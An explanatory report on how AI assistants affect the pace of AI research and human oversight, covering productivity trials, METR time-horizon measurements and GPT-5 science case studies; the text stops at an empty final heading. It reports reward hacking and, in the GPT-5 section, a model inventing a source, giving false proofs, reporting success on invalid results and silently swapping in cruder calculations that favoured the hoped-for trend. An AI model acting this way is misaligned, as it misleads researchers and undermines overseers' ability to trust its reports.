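# AI assistants in research and engineering: their effect on the pace of AI development and on human oversight

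## The question asked of GPT-4 and the terms needed to answer it

An AI assistant is a program, based on a large language model, that answers questions or drafts text and code while a person works. An AI agent works more independently, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser to carry out a task of many steps and reporting back at the end. Programmers, scientists and the people who build AI systems use both. The work of building AI systems is called AI research and development (AI R&D). It covers the ideas, code, data, experiments, training runs and analysis that go into better AI systems, and it includes safety research.

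When OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, people asked whether assistants like it could speed up technological development, especially the development of AI itself, and whether they could help humans supervise AI systems whose work humans cannot check alone. The first question bears on how soon much more capable systems might arrive, and the second on whether anyone will be able to catch those systems' mistakes.

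### Speeding up AI research before automating it

A month after GPT-4 came out, Ajeya Cotra discussed how AI could affect the pace of AI research in *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023). She challenged the usual version of an idea from the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In that version, humans do all the AI research until somebody builds such a machine, which then does all of it.

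Cotra thought this too all-or-nothing. GPT-4 could not take over AI research, but it could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs, and several machine-learning researchers she knew were already giving it small tasks. When ChatGPT went down for six hours, one of them put off coding until it came back. Cotra argued that delegating even a little work to today's models makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation can handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers delegate more, which makes the following generation easier still to build. What she called "lesser models" could therefore speed up AI development a great deal before any system can do the whole job. If nothing fundamental blocks this loop, models end up doing all of the research, and Cotra guessed that full human obsolescence would follow in less than a year.

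She left open how much of the acceleration comes before full automation and how much after. This matters a lot because if most of it comes before, people get years of visibly quickening progress in which to measure what is happening and react. Otherwise, they get a period of mildly useful assistants and then a jump in the pace of progress.

In a footnote, Cotra acknowledged that calculators, search engines and better programming languages also made researchers more productive without leading to an explosion. She argued that language models could bring bigger and broader gains, which could keep growing with each jump in scale. In 2023 this was a conjecture about future models. Her evidence was a handful of anecdotes, and she said she would love to see systematic data.

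Later data did not settle the argument. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the subject in July 2025, and the workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes much the same split. Some observers see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see something like the move from paper to digital spreadsheets. The report adds that the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new measurements may not resolve their disagreement.

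### Supervising work that is costly or hard to judge

The supervision question is older than GPT-4. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explained it with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Its designers want an office that would still please its user after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that learns from the second signal can score well by hiding the mess under the rug. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its measured score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure.

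Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting a system to behave well when its overseers can evaluate it properly only occasionally. One suggestion they made was to combine a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones, and to have the system learn when the quick ones are reliable.

The overseer in that example lacks only time, and could inspect the office given a free afternoon. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addresses a harder case, in which the overseer also lacks knowledge. It defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Its example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also a lot of outdated and debunked research and uninformed social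 media posts. Someone without medical training who asks it a question has no straightforward way to tell which of these the answer came from. Bowman and colleagues also tried out an experimental design for such cases, called "sandwiching", in which non-experts work with a model and experts then judge how well they did. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, includes both difficulties under scalable oversight: frequent human evaluation is too expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for humans to evaluate.

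Much of the optimism about supervising stronger systems rests on the hope that checking work is easier than producing it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but confirming that every row, column and box holds each digit once takes a couple of minutes and no talent. If all work were like this, a weak supervisor could oversee a far stronger worker by sending back whatever failed the check. The office floor is different, because a quick check tests the wrong thing and a proper one may take longer than the cleaning did.

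AI research contains work of both kinds. A computer can usually measure in minutes whether a program runs faster than the old version. It may take months to find out whether a team chose the right research direction, and the team may still disagree at the end.

Models have improved more on tasks that are easy to verify than on tasks that call for judgement. Redwood Research describes their progress on easy-to-verify software engineering (SWE) tasks in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did well where a computer could check success and worse where the task called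 for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. This is partly because reinforcement learning trains models by rewarding success, which is hard to do when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear.

Models advance fastest where humans can most easily check their work, which is only partly reassuring for supervision. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes human reviewers checking suspicious runs for reward hacks before the scores count, even on tasks with automatic scoring. And most of the decisions that steer a research programme are hard to check.

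### A faster task, a fuller week, a faster field

"Uplift" is the usual word for how many times faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. The number means little unless the reader knows whether it measures the speed of a single task, the amount of work a person finishes, or the progress of a whole field. People often conflate these measures.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how much they can differ. Each of its five engineers works 40 hours a week and prepares four experiments in that time. Each spends 10 hours writing code and 30 reading results, deciding what to try next and talking to colleagues. The laboratory then adopts an assistant that lets the engineers write code five times as fast.

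On the task of coding, the uplift is 5. The old week's work now takes 32 hours, because the ten hours of coding have shrunk to two. An engineer who spends the eight spare hours on more of the same mix of work prepares five experiments where she used to prepare four, so the uplift on her output is 1.25. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

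which here is 1 / (0.75 + 0.05). An assistant that wrote the code instantly would only bring the figure to about 1.33, because the other 30 hours would remain.

The five engineers now have 25 experiments ready each week, up from 20. But the laboratory's computers can run only 20 a week, which they were already doing, so the laboratory learns about as much as it did before. It could gain something by picking the best 20 of the 25, if its staff can tell which those are, but that takes judgement, which the assistant did not speed up. If every laboratory in the field is in the same position, the field moves at its old pace even though coding is five times as fast.

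An assistant might also speed up the field a good deal without showing uplift on any task, if it saved nobody any time but steered the engineers away from hopeless experiments.

In November 2026, METR reported on eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over the year from October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The first figure, which describes people's output, is about six times the second, which describes the progress of one company's models.

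Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the figure of 12 very little weight because staff put little effort into answering informal polls and because a gain for one employee does not produce an equal gain for the company. The figure of 1.9 deserves more trust, though it too comes from tasks that are easy to verify, and METR warned that it may overstate the real improvement.

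### How far behind GPT-4 is

Findings about AI assistants apply to the particular models studied, and models change quickly. Comparing results from different years therefore requires a measure of how capable each model was. The most convenient measure is METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the working time a skilled human needs.

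Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and times the attempts that succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

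*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a task takes a human, *p*(*t*) is the model's predicted chance of completing it, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

METR (2026) gives the GPT-4 of March 2023 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours. METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a piece on the result in the newsletter Faster, Please!, repeats this caution. The suite had few hard tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

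The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 270, but this somewhat overstates the progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI models. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Counting only the increase above 30 minutes leaves a factor of 32, which is still a very large change in about three years.

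A 16-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works alone for 16 hours; agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the model can do two days of an employee's job, because the people METR timed had no background on the tasks, much like new hires, and the tasks were self-contained with clear criteria for success. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces goals shift during the work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether a task was done well. The time horizon therefore mostly measures performance on work that is easy to check.

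This measure is still enough to show that the early evidence is dated. By this measure, GPT-4 could complete a few minutes' work about half the time, so findings from 2023 about people working with it may have very little bearing on assistants now.

### More to check, and help with checking

If Cotra's loop is running at all, it speeds up research and also gives people more work to judge. Researchers who delegate more get back more code, experiments and analysis, and somebody has to decide whether to rely on it. Toner and colleagues list two ways automating AI R&D could raise the risks: humans could understand and control less of the research, and they could have less time to notice problems and respond.

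Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before any of that output goes beyond what an expert could understand. If they are right, overseers will face the shortage of time that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 before they face the shortage of knowledge that concerned Bowman and colleagues.

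In the hypothetical laboratory, a reviewer who used to spend an hour on each of 20 experiments now has 25 to review and 48 minutes for each. An assistant that finds errors might make up for the lost 12 minutes, or for much more. But it might also miss the same kinds of error that the first assistant made, leaving the reviewer with less time to find them and more confidence in the results.

Cotra, who has since joined METR, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in safety work. She thought that progress would slow if people kept checking everything, but that they would give the AI systems the power to take over if they stopped. Avoiding both problems would require a method that lets people rely on a model's work without redoing it. Bowman and colleagues expected any such method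 to involve getting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models.

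## Randomised trials of programmers with AI assistants

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure how much AI helps with a task. Researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without AI, then compare how long the work takes or how much gets done. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the AI. Programmers are convenient subjects because their tools record what they do and when. Their work also matters to the pace of AI development, because building AI systems takes a lot of code.

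### Copilot on a toy problem and in three companies

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* what was, to their knowledge, the first controlled experiment of this kind with professional programmers. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers through the website Upwork and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. They randomly assigned 45 to use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types and then ran on Codex, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. The other 50 could use anything else, including internet search. The task was complete when the server passed twelve automated tests, which all the programmers could read in advance. They earned $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

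Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) was 21% to 89%.

This is a big effect, but the task was close to ideal for the tool. The server did not have to handle real network traffic, the programmers did not have to understand an existing program first, and nobody judged the quality of the code. GitHub makes Copilot, and three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

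*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with Copilot in developers' ordinary jobs. Microsoft started one with 1,746 developers in September 2022. Accenture followed in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer started a third that autumn with 3,054. The companies ran the experiments themselves to decide whether to adopt Copilot, and later shared the data. Microsoft and Accenture randomised which developers could use Copilot, while the manufacturer gave everybody access within weeks and randomised the timing.

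Many developers ignored the offer. In the first two weeks at Microsoft only 8.5% of the invited group signed up, and it took two reminder emails the following February to bring the figure to 42.5%. Simply comparing users with non-users would mislead, because people who try new tools early may differ from those who don't. Cui and colleagues instead compared everyone who got an invitation with everyone who did not, and scaled up the difference:

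effect of using the tool = (difference in output between the groups) / (difference in the share using it)

Suppose 40% of the invited developers take up the tool, none of the others do, and the invited group as a whole gets 10% more done. If the invitation affects output only through use of the tool, the developers who took it up must have gained about 25% (10% divided by 0.4). This division magnifies random noise by the same factor, so the estimates were imprecise even with thousands of developers. The regression in the paper applies this method week by week and gives more weight to weeks in which the groups' use of Copilot differed most.

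Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, where a pull request is a bundle of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and merge. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 6% to 46%. The estimates for the individual companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture also began another experiment but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. A rough estimate from the remaining data was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error nearly as large. Including that estimate lowers the combined figure from 26% to 21%. The abstract of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, as published in *Management Science*, still reports 26% and notes that results vary across the experiments.

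In both trials, less experienced programmers seemed to gain more. At Microsoft, junior developers completed 40% more pull requests with Copilot and senior ones 7% more, though the difference could be due to chance. The effect on experts therefore remained unclear. It was also unclear how well pull requests measure output. Cui and colleagues argued that each company's conventions keep the size of pull requests fairly stable, but a programmer with an AI tool might split the same work into more, smaller pull requests, raising the count without getting more done.

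### Sixteen experts and a coin toss

METR designed a trial to deal with both problems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway.

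Each programmer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. Because the tasks were fixed before the toss, the way programmers later divided up the work could not make AI look better. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool they liked or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which averaged about two hours each.

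Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval ran from 2% longer to 39% longer.

The 19% comes from a comparison that adjusts for difficulty. By bad luck the coin had sent slightly longer tasks to the AI side, judging by the forecasts, so the raw averages show an even larger slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β*·AI + *δ*·log *F* + *ε*

where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 if not, *F* is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is everything the equation leaves out. The proportional change in working time is then e^*β* − 1, and a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a *β* of about 0.17. The forecasts came before the coin toss, so they could not depend on its outcome, and including them removes a lot of noise.

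The result held up under several checks. Other statistical methods gave similar answers. On tasks with usable recordings, the length of the recordings implied a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times. The sample of sixteen people is small, and the interval starts at 2%, so the slowdown could be negligible. However, the trial makes it unlikely that these programmers got any substantial speed-up.

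Before the tasks, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a job that takes an hour without AI, those figures correspond to 46 and 48 minutes, but the programmers actually needed 71 minutes with AI. Outsiders' forecasts were even less accurate. Economists who read a detailed description of the trial predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

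The programmers misjudged how much time AI would save them overall, but they judged individual tasks fairly well. Their forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual time. They also had a fair idea of where AI would help more, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings.

People don't always overestimate how much AI helps them, so one can't simply discount what they report. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial underestimated it. On average they guessed that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, but the group that had it finished in less than half the time of the group without it.

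One possible reason for the gap in METR's trial is that people confuse ease with speed. The screen recordings show that programmers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the study ended, 69% kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues suggest that some may have been trading speed for comfort. Easier work might also seem to pass more quickly, but the trial did not test that.

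### Which explanations survive

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed, six probably did not, and the evidence on the other ten was unclear. Most of this evidence comes from splitting a small sample into smaller ones, so it's suggestive at best.

The programmers' familiarity with the code is a well-supported explanation for the slowdown. AI slowed them more on kinds of task they had done before and on tasks they could complete from memory. Some found it very useful for unfamiliar work. One programmer, who had never used a particular feature of the version-control system Git, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. The programmers also knew things about their projects that were not documented and that the AI therefore could not access, such as which odd-looking line must stay because old data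 depends on it. If experts gain least on work they know well, this also fits the hints from the Copilot trials that junior staff gain most.

High quality standards are also a plausible explanation, but this is harder to test because the projects generally had high standards, which left little to compare. The indirect evidence is fairly good. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. All of them reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In separate preliminary work, METR found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation and tests or broke the style rules. Such code might be good enough for a weekend project, but here someone had to finish it, which may be more trouble than writing the code oneself.

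Lack of practice with the tools looks like a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Nearly all the programmers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before, and those who had did no better than the rest. The slowdown also did not shrink when Becker and colleagues left out each programmer's first few tasks with AI.

The evidence on more experienced Cursor users is thin. One apparent exception, the only programmer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, was faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second programmer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had over 100 hours. That person had been slower with AI. With both counted, the estimated speed-up for this group falls from roughly 25% to roughly none. It remains possible that people need hundreds of hours to become good at working with AI.

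Most of the programmers used models that were at the frontier in early 2025, so a poor choice of model did not cause the slowdown. Becker and colleagues thought that better models might soon remove it, given how far agents had come in a year or two.

For these reasons, the trial is a poor guide to how AI assistants affect programmers who start a new project or work in an unfamiliar one. In AI research, an engineer who maintains a company's training code resembles METR's programmers, but a researcher who writes a throwaway script for one experiment is more like someone starting a new project.

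### The programmers who would not go back

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones submitted over 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned against putting much weight on them.

AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for the ten returning programmers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The 18% speedup is hard to compare with the 19% slowdown found less than a year earlier, because it covers only those of the original programmers who were willing to come back.

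METR's experiment ran into trouble because it requires people to do half of their tasks without AI, and more and more programmers did not want to. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so they gave up less money by refusing. Some declined to take part. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them twenty.

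A hypothetical programmer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. AI makes no difference on seven of them and cuts each of the other three to twelve minutes, so using it on all ten would cut her total time from 20 hours to 14.6, or by 27%. But she dreads having to do those three by hand, so she submits only the other seven to the trial. The trial then finds that AI saves her no time, even though the coin toss is fair and the arithmetic is correct.

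The same thing happens with people if those who gain the most from AI are the least willing to give it up. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks tend to be the long ones, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. METR concluded that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real effect, and that programmers probably gain more from AI than they did a year earlier.

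This argument assumes that people hold back the tasks where AI actually saves time, rather than those where they only think it does or where it makes the work more pleasant. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its programmers liked working with AI even while it slowed them down. But they did know which tasks suited AI better. A programmer who wrongly believes that AI speeds up everything will still hold back the tasks where it helps most, as long as she ranks them correctly. So METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but these data don't show how large it is.

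Agents also made working time harder to measure. Some programmers did something unrelated while an agent worked, then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken them. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for people who run several agents at once, who may be the people who gain most.

There is no obvious fix. METR could assign each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, so that programmers could no longer choose which tasks to submit for randomisation. But recruiting would be even harder, and the estimate would be less precise for the same number of people. METR could instead hand out fixed tasks, as Peng and colleagues did, but would lose the realism that made the 2025 trial worth running. Shorter and better-paid experiments might help for a while. But as AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which will make its effect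 harder to measure with trials of this kind.

### Asking people what they gain

After trials ran into difficulty, METR turned to a survey. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI affected their work (METR, 2026). The median respondent said that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. When asked about speed, the median respondent said that AI made their work 3 times as fast.

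METR had expected speed to come out higher, because people take on different work once they have AI. One of its examples is an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. By the measure of speed, that week's work is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

times as fast as it would have been without AI. But without AI the academic would never have built the website, and having it makes the week only a little more valuable. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI R&D. It suspects that people who answer Anthropic's staff surveys think of the time their present tasks would have taken by hand, which would make their figures too high.

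Even the lower figures may be unreliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Two questions that should have produced nearly equivalent answers did not. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the programmers in the first trial were, reported the lowest gains of any group. Their estimates may be more accurate than everyone else's, or they may have overcorrected and reported gains that were too low.

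The respondents also estimated how much AI had increased the value of their work a year earlier, in March 2025, and their median answer was a factor of 1.3. METR points out that the programmers in its first trial believed AI was helping them by about that much at the time. Their recorded times showed a slowdown. The two groups did different work, and the survey asked about value rather than time, so 1.3 could still be right for the respondents. But this is the only period for which a survey answer can be compared with a trial, and the answer matches what the programmers believed rather than what METR measured. The same respondents expect a factor of 2.5 by March 2027.

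Forecasts of AI progress depend on numbers like these. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the uplift that engineers report to estimate whether AI progress is close to speeding up without any growth in outside inputs. If engineers overstate their uplift, the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is weaker than this estimate suggests.

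### More commits, fewer releases per commit

Even if programmers write code much faster, that code still has to become software that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and combined their public activity with records of their use of AI tools. Demirer also worked on both of the Copilot studies.

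This was a matched event study, not a randomised trial. It compares people who start using a tool with similar people who have not, before and after the start. This avoids METR's recruitment problem, because nobody has to give up AI. Its weakness is that people choose when to start. A developer might pick up a new agent because a busy project is beginning, and matching on past behaviour won't fully correct for that.

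Demirer and colleagues counted commits, the small saved changes that programmers make to code. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, or published versions, so developers made fewer than half as many releases per commit as before.

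The effect looks even larger when measured earlier in the process. For the latest tools in the same study, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. These are different measures from the 180% and the 30%, but they show the same steep decline between writing code and releasing it. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which lie somewhere between a commit and a release, and this is a reason not to read their 26% as 26% more useful software.

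Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another: at zero, output needs the two in fixed proportions, and the higher the number, the more easily one can make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula from economics gives a feel for 0.25. Let *A* be the work that AI multiplies and *H* the human effort that goes into a release, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build, and give them equal weight, purely for illustration:

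*Y* = (½·*A*^−3 + ½·*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. With *A* and *H* both at 1, output *Y* is 1. Raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, raises output only to 1.24, and raising it without limit brings output no higher than 1.26. With *A* at 2.8, a 10% increase in human effort raises output to 1.36, which is more than increasing *A* alone could achieve.

The same numbers also have less pessimistic explanations. Commits have no fixed size, so people who work with agents may save smaller changes more often. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, and some of the extra work may not have been released yet. In either case, the number of releases would understate the real gain. The human bottleneck is still plausible, because somebody has to review the extra code before it is released.

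In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. According to MIT Sloan, neither downloads nor user reviews rose to match. The new apps may still have value. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so a better app may take users from a worse one without changing total usage.

An AI company faces only some of these obstacles. Its researchers don't need strangers to download their code, and they can stop work on an experiment's script once the experiment has run. They can therefore skip some of the steps between a commit and a release, so coding gains may increase final output more inside a laboratory than on GitHub. Computing power and judgement would still limit those gains, as in the hypothetical laboratory with five engineers, where neither grew along with the code.

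## Scientists working with language models

Programmers can usually find out whether code works by running it, but a wrong scientific idea may look right until somebody completes a proof or runs an experiment. How much a language model speeds up scientists' work therefore depends on how they check its output.

Chemists connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment soon after it came out. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 planned experiments and could search the web and equipment manuals, run Python code and control hardware. The researchers asked it to carry out two well-known reactions for joining carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. Coscientist looked up suitable conditions online, chose the right ingredients for each reaction from a plate of chemicals, calculated the amounts and wrote a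 program for a robot that moves liquids. It got the name of one command wrong, found the right one in the robot's manual and corrected the program. Chemical analysis showed that both reactions had produced the intended substances.

People supplied the goal, the chemicals, the robot and the manual, and moved the plates by hand. The work showed that a language model could turn a request in plain English into a working experiment. It did not test whether GPT-4 could discover new chemistry, because both reactions had been standard for decades.

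### Three problems put to GPT-5

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) collects cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 helped with real research. Seven of the fourteen authors worked for OpenAI, and the group picked cases where the model had contributed something, so the collection shows that GPT-5 can help with research but not how often it does. The authors are fairly frank about mistakes, though, and link to many of the conversations.

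One case concerns a problem that Paul Erdős published in 1992 about squarefree numbers, which are not divisible by any perfect square other than 1. Erdős asked how large a set of numbers from 1 to *N* can be if *ab* + 1 is not squarefree for any *a* and *b* in the set, including when *a* and *b* are the same. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, which leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25, form such a set because 25 always divides *ab* + 1. They make up 4% of all numbers. The question was whether any other such set contains more numbers when *N* is large.

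Wouter van Doorn had shown, in a comment on a website that collects Erdős's problems, that no such set can contain more than about 10.5% of the numbers. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia, took another commenter's suggestion and asked GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer, to develop it into a proof. After 21 minutes the model produced a new idea. If the set contains even one number *b* whose remainder is neither 7 nor 18 (18 works just as 7 does), that number restricts all the others.

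For the 92% of numbers with neither remainder, the condition on *a*² + 1 alone excludes all but 2.74%. For the other 8%, 25 cannot divide *ab* + 1, so the square of some other prime must, and this happens for at most 36.7% of them. The set can therefore contain at most

0.92 × 2.74% + 0.08 × 36.7% ≈ 5.5%

of the numbers. GPT-5's attempts to get from there down to 4% contained numerous errors, and the mathematicians finished the proof. They began with the case in which *b* is even. Then *ab* + 1 is odd, so 4 cannot divide it either, and the 36.7% falls to 15.6%. The total drops to 3.8%, so a set that contains such a *b* is smaller than the one Erdős already had. Similar arguments dispose of the remaining cases. Sawhney and his co-author Mark Sellke describe the result as a key step from GPT-5 between two layers of human mathematics.

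The second case went less smoothly. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that can be stated in terms of drawings of *n* points with lines joining some of the pairs. A parity check picks out certain pairs and requires that an even number of them be joined. The question is how few checks can rule out every clique, meaning every drawing in which some group of points is fully joined and there are no other lines. With three points, one check requiring an even number of lines is enough, because a clique has either one or three. With four points this check no longer works, because the clique of all four has six lines.

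GPT-5 correctly found that about *n* checks always suffice, but then claimed that no one could manage with substantially fewer. It gave several false proofs of this and invented a source in which one of the two men had asked the question on a website and received the answer *n*. When they challenged it, GPT-5 gave a correct and elegant proof that at least *n*/2 checks (rounded down) are necessary. The two men then found for themselves that *n*/2 is also enough.

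Guruswami and Gopalan were excited to have settled a question they had wondered about for years, but Noga Alon had published the same answer, with the same proof GPT-5 gave, nearly three years earlier. They had caught the false proofs, but nothing in the correct one showed where it came from. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro the question afresh, its response named Alon's paper.

The third case comes from Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In fusion experiments that compress a small capsule of fuel, the burn has to spread from a hot centre into the cold, dense fuel around it. Spears asked GPT-5 for a simplified model of this and for the density profile that lets the burn spread most easily. It set up the equations, supplied physical constants and wrote code within minutes. He thought the code alone would have taken him a few working days.

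Over the next few hours, GPT-5 returned noisy, empty or invalid results and reported success. It also replaced detailed calculations with cruder ones that showed the trend Spears was hoping for, without telling him. He caught such problems because he knew the physics, and GPT-5 was good at fixing them once he pointed them out. As a further check, he had it help derive the best profile from theory, and the answer was close to the simulation result.

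Spears may not have caught every error. The theory depends on alpha particles from fusion carrying heat ahead of the burn. The program printed with the case contains a function for how far these particles travel but never uses it, so the program heats the fuel only where the reactions take place. Spears describes this program as the complete code behind the main result. If this version produced the result, the agreement between theory and simulation is weaker evidence than it seems.

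Spears estimated that six hours had replaced six person-months, a factor of about 1,000. At 160 working hours a month, six person-months is 960 hours, so the factor is 160. Both figures depend on an estimate of how long the work would have taken otherwise, and programmers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about a similar comparison.

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who contributed to the same collection, found GPT-5 very useful when he asked it precise questions. It found lemmas for him and explained within seconds why some of his ideas could not work. When he was vaguer, it responded that his ideas did work and filled in details that did not hold up when examined closely. He had not yet seen a model make a decisive contribution to his research.

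### Seven hundred manuscripts and a proof checker

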